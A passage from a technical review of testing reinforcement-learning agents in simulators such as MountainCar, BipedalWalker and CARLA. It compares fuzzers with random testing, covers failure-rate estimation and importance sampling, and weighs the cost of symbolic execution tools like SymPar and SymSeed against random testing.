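To see why their method worked, Lin and colleagues trained more agents for Cart Pole, LunarLander and Mountain Car, using eight training algorithms in total. They ran up to 100,000 tests on each agent and plotted the failures.

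Many failures formed solid blocks, which tended to lie where the task was hardest, whichever algorithm had trained the agent. A tester can therefore often guess where to start without knowing anything about the agent. Other failures were isolated and scattered across the range. Prior Random Testing found some of these by spreading its cases evenly, but it could not reach them quickly.

The guess about difficulty can also be wrong. In the main Mountain Car experiment, the failures were centred on a starting position of about −0.3, but the method began testing near −0.5. This is probably why it needed more tests in Mountain Car than in Cart Pole or LunarLander.

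The car that brakes at 49.5 metres is a more extreme example. At 20 m/s, the hardest start from which it can avoid a crash is 40 metres from the obstacle, and it passes that test. It crashes only when it starts within narrow bands, such as 49.5 to 50 metres and 59.5 to 60 metres. These bands cover 5% of starts from 40 to 110 metres. Starting with the hardest cases doesn't help find them, so the tester has to rely on the evenly spread tests.

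Test cases are also much harder to spread evenly when there are many dimensions. A Humanoid test case consists of 47 numbers, so trying just the lowest and highest value of each, in every combination, would take 2⁴⁷ tests, or about 140 trillion. Lin and colleagues therefore left Humanoid out of their study of failure shapes.

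## What heuristic search gives up

Heuristic search works on simulators that symbolic execution cannot handle, but the tester can no longer show that an agent is safe and may also get thousands of failures that are nearly all alike. These losses vary with the tool and the simulator, and a benchmark published in July 2026 gives the most direct measurements of them.

### Twelve hours per method

Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzers with random testing on the MountainCar, BipedalWalker and CARLA agents from the first section. They ran each method for 12 hours on each agent and repeated every run five times. They call quality-diversity search QDFuzz, and they used the updated version of MDPFuzz that followed the replication study. The table shows the average number of crashes, the number of tests, and the share of tests that crashed.

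| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 of 626,885 (0.91%) | 8,026 of 444,764 (1.81%) | 157 of 2,377 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 of 446,376 (1.31%) | 11,945 of 359,301 (3.32%) | 291 of 1,909 (15.19%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 of 86,480 (1.21%) | 1,000 of 87,379 (1.14%) | 140 of 2,217 (6.33%) |
| Diffusion model | 1,210 of 247,001 (0.49%) | 1,050 of 100,906 (1.04%) | 188 of 2,380 (7.92%) |
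| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 of 86,868 (1.21%) | 97 of 7,413 (1.32%) | 77 of 2,067 (3.81%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 of 453,012 (1.20%) | 7,330 of 131,919 (5.56%) | 195 of 2,175 (9.02%) |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in all three environments, although its lead over random testing in MountainCar was only 2%. Random testing beat the other four fuzzers in MountainCar and BipedalWalker, and two of them in CARLA.

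Speed explains much of this. In BipedalWalker, QDFuzz's tests crashed three times as often as random ones, but it ran fewer than a third as many, so it found slightly fewer crashes in total. In CARLA, a random test takes about 18 seconds, so the time a fuzzer spends choosing the next test matters much less. All six methods ran around 2,000 tests there, so a fuzzer that chose better tests could find more crashes in total.

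CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also stopped early because they discard starting cases quickly. They ran out of cases within four hours in MountainCar and within eight in BipedalWalker. CureFuzz may drop each starting case after one crash, since its initial pool had 1,000 cases and it found 1,000 crashes in every BipedalWalker run.

The counts are a poor measure of how many separate faults an agent has. Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as different if their starts or traces differ, so a car that hits the same wall from 50 metres and from 50.1 metres adds two to the total.

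The benchmark also reports alterations per crash as one of its efficiency measures. In MountainCar, MDPFuzz needed about one and the diffusion tool nearly 1,000. MDPFuzz ran about 76 tests for each crash it found, so the measure can't be counting every test. It probably counts only the alterations that turned an original start into the one that crashed.

### Regions the search never visits

The fuzzers could alter 63 of the 66 numbers in a CARLA test case. Testing every combination of just two values for each would take 2⁶³ (about 9 × 10¹⁸) tests, but a 12-hour run has time for about 2,000. Heuristic search therefore depends on failures filling large regions of the input space, or on the score leading it to the small ones.

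A search can also miss failures that more computing time would not help it find. Uesato and colleagues tried rerunning every start from which the agent had failed during training, beginning with the most recent. This often found a failure much sooner than random testing. However, one of their five simulated humanoids had learned to handle all of these starts but still fell from others, so they had to go back to random testing to find a failure.

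A tester cannot tell from the output of a heuristic search whether a region is safe or the search never tried it. The mouse's execution tree, by contrast, assigned every starting position to a path, so the tester could see that no position was missing.

### What a clean result means

Random testing does support a conclusion when it finds nothing. If an agent fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the failure rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

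(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need three million failure-free tests, which would take about 21 months at the speed of random testing in the CARLA benchmark.

The formula requires tests that are independent of each other and drawn from the situations the agent will face. A guided search breaks both conditions. The car from the previous section brakes at 49.5 metres and crashes from 5% of starts between 40 and 110 metres. A search that begins with the hardest starts might run 10,000 tests between 40 and 45 metres and find no crash. The formula would then give a failure rate below 0.03%, when the true rate is over 160 times as high.

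The share of a heuristic search's tests that fail is an equally unreliable estimate of the agent's failure rate. In the benchmark, random testing's shares were close to the failure rates Kang and colleagues had measured beforehand, such as 7.2% in CARLA. But 15.19% of MDPFuzz's CARLA tests crashed, about twice the measured rate, and only 3.81% of SeqDivFuzz's did, about half of it.

Researchers who test ordinary programs have another way to interpret tests that find no failures. *STADS* (2018) treats each kind of run as a species in an ecological survey. If many species have appeared only once, others are probably still unseen. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test shows a new species is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* applies this estimate to campaigns that find no bugs. If 20 species appeared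 once each in 10,000 tests, the next test has about a 0.2% chance of showing a new one. A failure would be a new species, so its estimated chance is no higher than that.

For an agent, the estimate depends on what counts as a kind of run. If any small difference in position makes a new kind, almost every run is new and the estimate stays near 100%. If the kinds are very broad, they may all soon have appeared many times, and the estimate falls to zero even though a rare crash is still possible.

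The species method also assumes that tests are independent. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that this holds for fuzzers that ignore earlier results, but not for those that learn from them. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz call the problem adaptive bias, because the chance of finding a given error rises as the search goes on. They developed two classes of estimator that account for it in ordinary programs.

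### Correcting for where the search looked

If the tester knows how likely the search was to choose each start, importance sampling can correct the estimate. It weights each failure by the start's normal probability divided by its probability in the search.

Suppose 1% of roads are icy, but the tester runs half of 1,000 tests on ice. Each icy test gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each dry test gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the car crashes in 100 of the icy tests and none of the dry ones, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.2%. A simple count would give 10%. The weighted estimate is correct on average only if the search has some chance of choosing every start that can lead to a failure. The fuzzers in the benchmark don't normally provide the probability of choosing each start, because each new case depends on a long history of alterations.

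Uesato and colleagues designed a search that does estimate the failure rate. They trained a neural network to predict failures, using data from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which failed more often. They then drew random starts and kept each one with a probability that rose with its predicted risk. The table shows how many tests were needed for a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three.

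| Agent | Random testing | Guided and weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated racing car | 11,000 | 750 |
| Simulated humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The method relies on the final agent failing in similar ways to its weaker versions. If the network assigns a very low risk to a dangerous start, the search will rarely try it, and the estimate will usually be too low. In the icy-road example, a single crash on a dry road would nearly double the estimate, so the estimate depends heavily on whether one appears.

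*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that such an error can stay hidden. Suppose side winds follow a normal distribution and a car crashes if the wind is more than 4 standard deviations to the right or more than 3 to the left. A search finds the crashes on the right and centres its tests there. Each test then has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching the crashes on the left. The estimated crash rate settles at about 0.003%, while the true rate is 0.138%, 44 times as high. The weighted results agree well, so the tester sees no sign of the error.

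They estimate an upper limit on the failure probability instead of an exact figure. A classifier learns to mark out a region that contains every failure, and the method estimates the probability of the whole region. Any error then makes the agent look more dangerous than it is. The guarantee assumes that if some condition causes a failure, a more severe one does too. The car that brakes at 49.5 metres violates this assumption, because it crashes from 49.7 metres but stops from 45, which is the more severe condition.

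Long episodes are also difficult because the search may have to choose a disturbance at every step. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) makes that choice depend on the current state. In four test systems, this method estimated failure probability more accurately than random testing or earlier forms of importance sampling.

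### Many crashes of few kinds

Kang and colleagues measured variety by sorting the starts that led to crashes into clusters of similar configurations and, separately, the traces of the crashed runs into clusters of similar behaviour. They chose the number of clusters using a score that compares clusters with each other, so the number is always at least 2. The table shows averages over five runs.

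| Method | BipedalWalker: kinds of start | BipedalWalker: kinds of crash | CARLA: kinds of start | CARLA: kinds of crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| Diffusion model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

In CARLA, MDPFuzz found nearly twice as many crashes as random testing, but only 2 kinds of crash, compared with 6.2 for random testing. The loss of variety was much smaller in BipedalWalker. QDFuzz, which is designed to find varied failures, only just beat random testing in BipedalWalker and did worse than random testing in CARLA. All six methods found 2.0 kinds of crash in MountainCar, which is too simple to distinguish them.

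The paper's text says SeqDivFuzz had the most varied crash behaviour in BipedalWalker, with a score of 8, but the table lists 8.0 as its score for starts and the minimum of 2.0 as its score for crashes. The table is almost certainly right, because the text elsewhere names QDFuzz as the leader for crash behaviour and describes SeqDivFuzz as varied in its inputs but not its outputs. SeqDivFuzz therefore found varied failures in CARLA but not in BipedalWalker.

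The clusters seem to separate different kinds of failure. Kang and colleagues examined four BipedalWalker crashes from two clusters. In one cluster, the robot lost its footing at low speed and fell forwards. In the other, it failed to recover its balance and fell backwards. An engineer would probably need a different fix for each.

The methods also rarely found crashes from the same starts. Some of this is unavoidable, because two searches that alter real numbers will almost never produce exactly the same values. But Mazouni and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they plotted the failures from their replication of MDPFuzz. In CARLA and Coop Navi, random testing's failures were widely spread, while the fuzzers' failures clustered in areas that random testing covered less. The plots showed no clear difference in four of the other five tasks. They are only a rough guide, because they compress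 as many as 406 dimensions into two.

A tester with 12 hours would therefore benefit from dividing them between methods. Kang and colleagues suggest pairing a fast fuzzer such as MDPFuzz with one that looks for variety, such as QDFuzz. Based on their figures, random testing seems worth including too.

### Repeating a search and repeating a crash

The number of crashes MDPFuzz found in CARLA varied widely between runs, with an average of 291 and a standard deviation of about 160, or 55% of the average. If crashes were independent events, the standard deviation would typically be only √291 ≈ 17, or 6%. Random testing's count varied by 4.5%. MDPFuzz's count probably varied more because a fuzzer builds on what it has already found. A run that finds a cluster of crashes early keeps returning to it, while another run may never find that cluster.

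| Method | Average crashes in CARLA | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 157 | 4.5% |
| Diffusion model | 188 | 9.4% |
| CureFuzz | 140 | 41.6% |
| MDPFuzz | 291 | 55.1% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 77 | 66.9% |
| QDFuzz | 195 | 68.2% |

With only five runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for MDPFuzz's average extends from about 92 to 490, which includes random testing's 157. Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz's overall lead is statistically significant, but they give one result per method, not one per environment. The CARLA figures are weak evidence by themselves, but Mazouni and colleagues also found that fuzzers beat random testing in CARLA, which makes the advantage more believable. The variation matters more than the average to a tester who can do only one run.

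Repeating a single crash should be easier. In a deterministic simulator, the tester only has to restore the starting state and the random seed, but CARLA isn't always deterministic. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between CARLA runs with the same starting conditions and events. Mazouni and colleagues point out that CARLA randomly chooses which way other vehicles turn at a junction, and they know of no way to control this.

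A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same input. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin studied flaky tests in the CARLA driving simulator in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025). According to the summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), about a third of their driving scenarios were potentially flaky, and the causes included bugs in the simulator and its graphics engine. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists other possible causes for a simulated mobile robot, such as rounding, the order in which the computer handles events, and delays in messages between programs.

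A crash that doesn't recur still happened in the simulator, so the search remains sound in the sense used here. But an engineer can't replay the crash to study it, or easily tell whether a repair has worked.

### Failures that no policy could avoid

A fuzzer that looks for difficult cases sometimes produces impossible ones. Kang and colleagues exclude these by counting a crash only if a second policy succeeds on the same test. In random tests, the second policy never failed in MountainCar or BipedalWalker.

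The check also discards real bugs whenever both policies share a weakness. In the earlier example, a car decides every half second whether to brake and needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The agent under test brakes at 38 metres or closer, and the second policy brakes at 45 metres or closer.

| Start at 20 m/s | Agent under test | Second policy | Result of the check | Could any policy stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
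| 35 m | Crashes | Crashes | Discarded | No |
| 42 m | Crashes | Stops | Counted | Yes |
| 47 m | Crashes | Crashes | Discarded | Yes |

The check is right about the first two starts. It wrongly discards the third, because the second policy coasts from 47 metres to 37 and also brakes too late.

In CARLA, the agent under test failed 7.2% of random tests and the second policy failed 2.5%. Even if the agent also failed every test that the second policy failed, the check would discard only about a third of the agent's failures on these tests. But fuzzers look for difficult tests, where a second policy trained for the same task may also fail more often, so the check could discard a larger share of the crashes they find.

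In a random simulator, the check can also make the opposite mistake and count a crash as the agent's fault when no policy could have avoided it in the same traffic. This can happen when the second policy survives only because another driver happened to turn left instead of right.

Some testers use a rule instead of a second policy. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses language models to write scenarios that cause collisions in CARLA. It labels a collision avoidable if, at any moment it checks shortly before impact, the car had at least 5 metres of room to the side or more than v²/13 + 1.5 metres ahead. At a speed v of 20 m/s, the second distance is about 32 metres. In one of its two experiments, the rule labelled about 40% of the collisions avoidable. The rule is quick to calculate, but it ignores what the car could see. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the rule may label the collision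 avoidable because the road ahead was clear until it was too late to stop.

*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) also checks whether the car could have avoided the collision. In some of its tests, another vehicle left its course and drove straight at the car. The check classed these collisions as unavoidable, so that engineers could look at them last.

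A third option is to rule out impossible tests in advance. Lin and colleagues limited the range of starting states in their experiments and confirmed that even the hardest ones were solvable. For three of the four tasks, they also published reliable agents so that others could check that every failure had a solution. This works when a test case consists of a few numbers with clear meanings. But Kang and colleagues note that in CARLA, whether a test is possible depends on many unstated conditions, such as how the other vehicles are positioned relative to one another.

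### Losses that symbolic execution shares

Exhaustive symbolic execution avoids several of these problems, but on a complex simulator it misses any crash that lies beyond its step limit or on a path it didn't reach before time ran out. Both symbolic execution and heuristic search are therefore usually incomplete on a large simulator.

If symbolic execution explores a full ten-step tree and finds no failure, it rules out every failure within ten steps, provided the engine models the code exactly. An unfinished tree still shows which branches remain unexplored. Running a fuzzer for a million ten-step episodes without a failure shows only that those episodes didn't fail.

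Neither approach can find a failure that the simulator doesn't model. If the simulator has no ice, no search will find a car that skids on it. Simulators can also give different results for the same test. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) ran the same lane-keeping system on the same road in three simulators. The car reached the end of the road each time, but it failed the test in Donkey and BeamNG and passed in Udacity. Even a correct, complete proof for Udacity would not have revealed the failures in the other two.

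The test oracle sets a similar limit. If it checks only for collisions, a car that drives on the pavement without hitting anything will pass, whether a solver or a fuzzer chose the test.

### What the crashes are good for

A crash found by a fuzzer is a concrete run, so an engineer can replay it, see what went wrong and test a repair on it, provided the simulator behaves consistently. Crashes can also serve as training data. Kang and colleagues tried two such uses in BipedalWalker, but not in MountainCar, which they judged too simple, or in CARLA, where training would have taken over a month.

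They retrained the agent on the crashes each method found. The training data contained 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 from ordinary runs. Each crash step was ten times as likely to be chosen as an ordinary one, so crashes made up about half of what the agent learned from. They then ran the same method on the retrained agent for another 12 hours and tested the agent on 1,000 random configurations, 16 of which the original agent had failed.

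| Source of the crashes | Crashes the same method found, before and after | Failures in 1,000 random tests after retraining | Of these, tests the original agent had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 4,399 → 4,044 | 26 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 → 7,203 | 13 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | 804 → 804 | 17 | 13 |
| Diffusion model | 773 → 664 | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 → 75 | 16 | 14 |
| QDFuzz | 2,418 → 1,414 | 19 | 15 |

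The agent showed no clear improvement in ordinary use after retraining on the crashes. QDFuzz's crashes seem to have helped most, since QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes after the retraining, but the retrained agent failed 19 of the 1,000 random tests instead of 16. It passed 12 tests that it used to fail and failed 15 that it used to pass. With MDPFuzz's crashes, the agent also passed 12 tests that it used to fail, but it failed only nine that it used to pass. Differences of three failures in 1,000 tests could easily be due to chance.

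Kang and colleagues also tested each retrained agent with the other methods. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes led every method to find fewer crashes. The paper's text gives the improvements as 17.5% to 79.5%, but its table shows some much smaller ones, down to 2.0%. Retraining on other methods' crashes sometimes did harm. Random testing found 48% more crashes after the agent was retrained on CureFuzz's crashes. CureFuzz itself found the same number as before, so an engineer who checked the repair only with CureFuzz would have missed the harm.

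The second use was a monitor that warns when a run is about to crash. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers on 25-step sequences, taken from either just before a crash or a random point in a successful run. About 30% of the sequences came from crashes, so always predicting success would have been right about 70% of the time. The classifiers were right 93% to 100% of the time, even on crashes found by methods that were not in their training data. This suggests that the steps just before a crash look similar whichever method finds it.

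The experiment doesn't show how early the warning comes. The crash sequences run right up to the fall, so the classifier may have learned only to recognise a robot that is already toppling. False alarms could also be a nuisance. Their rate was typically around 0.24% per sequence, and a safe 300-step run contains 12 separate sequences. If false alarms occurred independently, about 2.8% of such runs would trigger at least one, while only 1.6% of this agent's runs end in a fall.

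## When symbolic analysis repays its cost, and how it can guide sampling

In an hour, a tester can run many random tests or fewer that a solver has chosen. The solver's tests are worthwhile only if each adds enough to make up for the time it takes to find. Böhme and Paul (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, calculated how much longer such a test can take before random testing becomes the better choice.

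### A limit on the time per test

Their model divides a program's inputs into regions. Within a region, either every input fails or none does, so one test shows whether they all fail. Random testing picks every input with equal probability and takes one unit of time per test, but it often picks inputs from regions it has already tested. Systematic testing analyses the program first and always picks an input from a new region. Each of its tests takes c units of time, including the analysis. Both methods aim for a given confidence x, the share of all inputs that lie in tested regions.

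Suppose there are 100 regions of equal size and c = 2. After 80 units of time, random testing has run 80 tests and covered about 55% of the inputs, while systematic testing has run 40 tests and covered 40%. Random testing then gains coverage more slowly because more of its tests fall in regions it has already covered. Both methods reach 80% after 160 units.

With k equal regions, random testing needs about k ln(1/(1 − x)) tests to reach confidence x, and systematic testing needs xk. If a random test takes one unit of time and a systematic test takes c units, the two methods take equally long when c = ln(1/(1 − x))/x, which is about 2.6 for a confidence of 90%.

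Systematic testing can afford more when the regions differ in size, because random tests rarely hit the small ones. A short calculation gives the limit for regions of any size:

1. If a region contains a share p of the inputs, n random tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−np), where e ≈ 2.718. On average, the region therefore adds at most p × e^(−np) to the untested share.
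2. This amount is largest when p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(en).
3. With k regions, the untested share is at most k/(en) on average. Random testing therefore reaches x after k/(e(1 − x)) tests at the latest.
4. Systematic testing takes cxk units to reach x, so it is slower whenever c is greater than

c₀ = 1 / (e × x × (1 − x))

Böhme and Paul derive the same formula in more steps. At 90% confidence, c₀ is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41 milliseconds for systematic testing to be more efficient. Staying under that limit doesn't guarantee that it will be. If the regions are equal, for example, a systematic test must take less than 26 milliseconds.

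| Confidence | Limit on c with equal regions | Limit on c with any regions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 95% | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| 99% | 4.7 | 37 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 3,700 |

Neither limit grows with the size of the program, so if c keeps growing with program size, it eventually passes both and random testing does better. This growth is possible because a run that is twice as long takes a simulator about twice the time, but its formula can take a solver far more than twice as long. A larger simulator also makes random tests slower, however, so c would stay the same if the analysis slowed down only in proportion.

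Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, simulated random and systematic testing with 1,000 regions and four patterns of region sizes. At 99% confidence, systematic testing was never able to take more than 7 units of time per test and still keep up with random testing, although the formula allows 37. They conclude that the formula is too generous, but it is almost exact when one region holds 97.3% of the inputs and the rest are small and equal. A reliable agent may come close to this pattern, since it succeeds from nearly all starts.

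### Rare failures favour the solver

A tester may care more about finding failures than about covering inputs. In n units of time, systematic testing runs n/c tests, so it has a chance of n/(ck) of reaching any given region. Random testing reaches a region with a share q of the inputs with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The two chances are equal when

c = n / (k × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ))

Böhme and Paul consider a program with a million paths, the rarest of which has a probability of 10⁻⁸. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, random testing runs 360,000 tests in one hour and has a 0.36% chance of taking the rarest path. In the same hour, a symbolic execution tool that needs one second per test tries 3,600 paths, which is also 0.36% of them. They therefore recommend the tool only if it needs less than about one second per test.

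One second is again an upper limit, because it is based only on the rarest path. If all million paths were equally likely, random testing would cover about 30% of them in the hour, and the symbolic tool would have to spend less than 12 milliseconds per test to cover as many.

The answer therefore depends mostly on how small the failing regions are. In one of the 2015 simulations, a few regions were huge, most were tiny, and the tiny ones were more likely to fail. Random testing found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests. Systematic testing could take 100 times as long per test and still find as many errors. The air-conditioning error described earlier is so unlikely to occur in a random test that almost any amount of analysis would have been worthwhile.

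Böhme and Paul also suggest combining the methods. The tester starts with random tests and switches to systematic testing when finding a new region at random would probably take longer than c. With 1,000 equal regions and c = 5, random testing finds the first 800 in about 1,600 units. Finding another would then take five random tests on average, so the tester switches, and systematic testing finds the last 200 in 1,000 units. The total is about 2,600 units, compared with 5,000 for systematic testing alone and about 7,500 for random testing alone.

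The tester doesn't need to know the number of regions in advance. In the simulations, the combined method switched after 25 consecutive tests found nothing new. It usually did better than either method alone, and otherwise did about as well as the better one.

### Where agents depart from the model

A confidence of 90% leaves a tenth of the inputs untested. The MountainCar agent in Kang and colleagues' benchmark failed from 1.1% of starts, and all of those could lie in the untested tenth. A tester would have to cover more than 98.9% of the starts to be sure of finding at least one failure. The limit on c would then be between 4.6 and 34, depending on the region sizes.

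The model also assumes that systematic testing can locate the regions. For an agent, a path through a whole episode can serve as a region if it includes the code of the simulator, the policy and the test oracle. The oracle's check is a branch, so the inputs that follow a given path either all pass or all fail. But an episode of 200 steps can have about 10⁶⁰ paths, and if they are of similar size, neither method will cover a noticeable share of them.

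Analysing a single step gives far fewer regions, but the states in a region no longer all pass or fail together. For example, all of Cart Pole's states fall into one region, so a single successful run would give 100% confidence in the agent by the model's definition.

Two other assumptions are easier to fix. The model requires that the same test always gives the same result, so a tester must treat the simulator's random draws as part of the input. It also treats c as constant, although some formulas take a solver much longer than others. Böhme and Paul point out that real tools also test some regions twice and miss others, so they have even less time than the model allows.

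### How much time real simulators leave

Kang and colleagues' benchmark lets us express the limit in seconds. Dividing 12 hours by the number of random tests gives the average time per test, and multiplying that by 4.1 gives the longest a systematic test could take at 90% confidence. The last column shows this limit minus the time needed to run the test.

| Environment | Random test | Limit for a systematic test | Left for analysis |
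|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 0.07 s | 0.28 s | 0.21 s |
| BipedalWalker | 0.10 s | 0.40 s | 0.30 s |
| CARLA | 18 s | 74 s | 56 s |

These figures are only illustrative, since the simulators don't satisfy all of the model's assumptions, but they show how little time a fast simulator leaves for symbolic analysis. When Zhu and colleagues ran KLEE on ordinary programs, the average solver query took 0.28 seconds for cJSON, the smallest program. One query of that length would exceed MountainCar's time allowance.

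CARLA's 56 seconds is long enough for 200 queries of that length. But CARLA is slow because it calculates detailed physics and graphics, which also make it hard to analyse. The average query for gzip, another of the programs, took 192 seconds, which is longer than CARLA's 56 seconds.

Zhu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the code, which cut gzip's average query to 4.2 seconds, so 13 queries would fit into 56 seconds. Rewriting a simulator's code might save a similar amount of time.

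Reusing the analysis also reduces the time it adds to each test. Suppose analysing a simulator takes 30 seconds and produces 70 starting states. For one agent, this adds 0.43 seconds to each test, about twice the limit for MountainCar. Using the same states to test ten versions of the agent reduces the added time to 0.04 seconds per test.

### Analysing one step and sampling the rest

One way to keep the analysis short is to run the simulator's code symbolically for only one step, then run the agent normally from the states the solver finds. The formulas don't grow with the length of the episode or have to include the neural network. SymPar, the method Ghaffari and colleagues applied to the mouse's room, does the symbolic part.

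SymPar collects the path conditions for each action, then combines them so that two states belong to the same region only if every action sends both along the same path. For example, suppose the car with realistic brakes is travelling at 20 m/s and decides once a second whether to brake or coast. It will crash within the next second if it brakes with the obstacle 17.5 metres away or closer, or if it coasts with the obstacle 20 metres away or closer.

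| Distance at 20 m/s | If the car brakes | If the car coasts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17.5 m | Crashes within a second | Crashes within a second |
| Over 17.5 m, up to 20 m | Still moving | Crashes within a second |
| Over 20 m | Still moving | Still moving |

Two actions with two outcomes each give four combinations. The solver discards the one in which braking causes a crash and coasting does not, because no state satisfies it. SymPar also adds a region for all the states the engine did not reach before its time ran out, so every state belongs to exactly one region.

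The number of regions is at least the largest number of paths for any single action, and at most the product of the path counts for all actions. In the mouse's room, the four actions have 5, 6, 2 and 7 paths, so there must be between 7 and 420 regions, and SymPar finds 51. The number of solver queries can grow exponentially with the number of actions. For example, ten actions with seven paths each have 7¹⁰ combinations, or about 280 million. Ghaffari suggests using a random subset of the actions in such cases, but has not tested how well this works.

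In the car example, analysing a single step does not distinguish between distances beyond 20 metres. The solver could return 30 metres, where a crash is already unavoidable; 40 metres, where the car has to brake at once; or 100 metres, where it is safe to coast. To find the 40-metre limit, the tester would have to analyse four steps, just as the backward computation needed four rounds.

### What SymPar achieved in training

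Ghaffari and colleagues used the regions to train simple agents that store what they learn in a table, with one entry per region. They compared SymPar with tile coding, which cuts the state space into equal rectangles, and with CAT-RL, which divides it during training. The figures are percentages of training episodes, and the remaining episodes ran out of time.

| Task | Regions in SymPar | Success: SymPar / tiles / CAT-RL | Failure: SymPar / tiles / CAT-RL |
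|---|---|---|---|
| Simple maze | 33 | 74.9 / 6.0 / 63.0 | under 0.1 / 7.1 / 5.0 |
| Two agents that must arrive together | 130 | 5.8 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 82.6 / 99.6 / 74.7 |
| Large grid with holes and gold | 73 | 18.4 / 9.6 / 2.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Small grid with holes and gold | 52 | 37.3 / 19.1 / 14.5 | 22.9 / 33.2 / 30.2 |
| Mouse's room | 51 | 13.2 / 0.0 / 1.7 | 4.8 / 0.0 / 1.5 |
| Braking car | 81 | 89.1 / 82.0 / 34.0 | 10.9 / 18.0 / 66.0 |
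| Mountain car | 70 | 82.2 / 59.4 / 78.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Random walk | 184 | 61.2 / 6.5 / 41.8 | 11.1 / 5.1 / 31.8 |

SymPar had the highest success rate in all eight tasks, but in three of them another method failed less often. In the mouse's room, the tile-coding agent never failed because all its episodes ran out of time. In the maze, SymPar needed 33 regions while tile coding used 10,000, so SymPar's agent could learn about each region from many more visits.

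Ghaffari and colleagues picked five regions in each of three tasks and started the trained agent from five states in each region. Within each region, the standard deviation of the rewards was at most 0.3% of their average. These agents use a table with one entry per region, so they choose the same action everywhere in a region. One test per region would be enough if this consistency held generally, but a neural-network policy receives the exact state and can succeed at one end of a region and fail at the other.

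### Starting episodes from the solver's states

SymPar's solver also produces an example state for every region, however small. *Symbolic State Seeding Improves Coverage Of Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaffari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds a separate method, SymSeed, around this idea. SymSeed makes both the state and the action symbolic, solves each path condition, and discards the action. In the mouse's room, one solution pairs the state (9, 1), next to the trap, with the action of moving right. SymSeed starts an episode at (9, 1) and lets the agent choose the move.

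Solvers tend to return the same solution each time, and asking for many different ones is slow. SymSeed therefore adds small random changes to each state to get more examples. Ghaffari leaves open how large these changes should be, and for very thin regions any change may be too large. The path from (9, 1) into the trap requires x to be exactly 9, so a mouse that starts at (9.1, 1) takes a different path. A tester could filter out such states by checking each altered state against the path condition, which only requires putting numbers into a formula.

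Ghaffari and colleagues tried SymSeed with seven learning algorithms and report that all of them learned faster and succeeded more often when some episodes began in the solver's states and the rest in random ones. The benefit was greatest when rewards were rare. In one task, an agent must deliver coffee and mail to an office and earns a reward only at the end. Starting an episode next to the office lets the agent discover the reward early.

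Ghaffari's thesis gives more detail on one task, in which a car must build up enough speed to climb two steep slopes. Ghaffari varied the share of episodes that started in the solver's states from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. Increasing the share sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. The graphs compare random starts with the best of the nine mixtures, which favours SymSeed because that mixture was chosen after the results were known.

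The thesis also states that agents explored fewer new states with SymSeed, but its figures for CAT-RL support this in only five of the ten settings. With random starts alone, the agent visited about 159,000 new states. It visited about 110,000 when 70% of episodes began in the solver's states, but about 195,000 when 20% did. A tester would often prefer more new states, since an unvisited state may hide a failure.

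### Finding the valid actions in a game

Symbolic execution can also analyse part of a large program when it can't analyse the rest. In *Automatic Action Space Specification for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Games via Program Analysis*, Volokh and Halfond used symbolic execution to work out which actions an agent can take in seven games built with Unity, a commercial game engine. They analysed only the code that handles the player's input and left out the physics and graphics.

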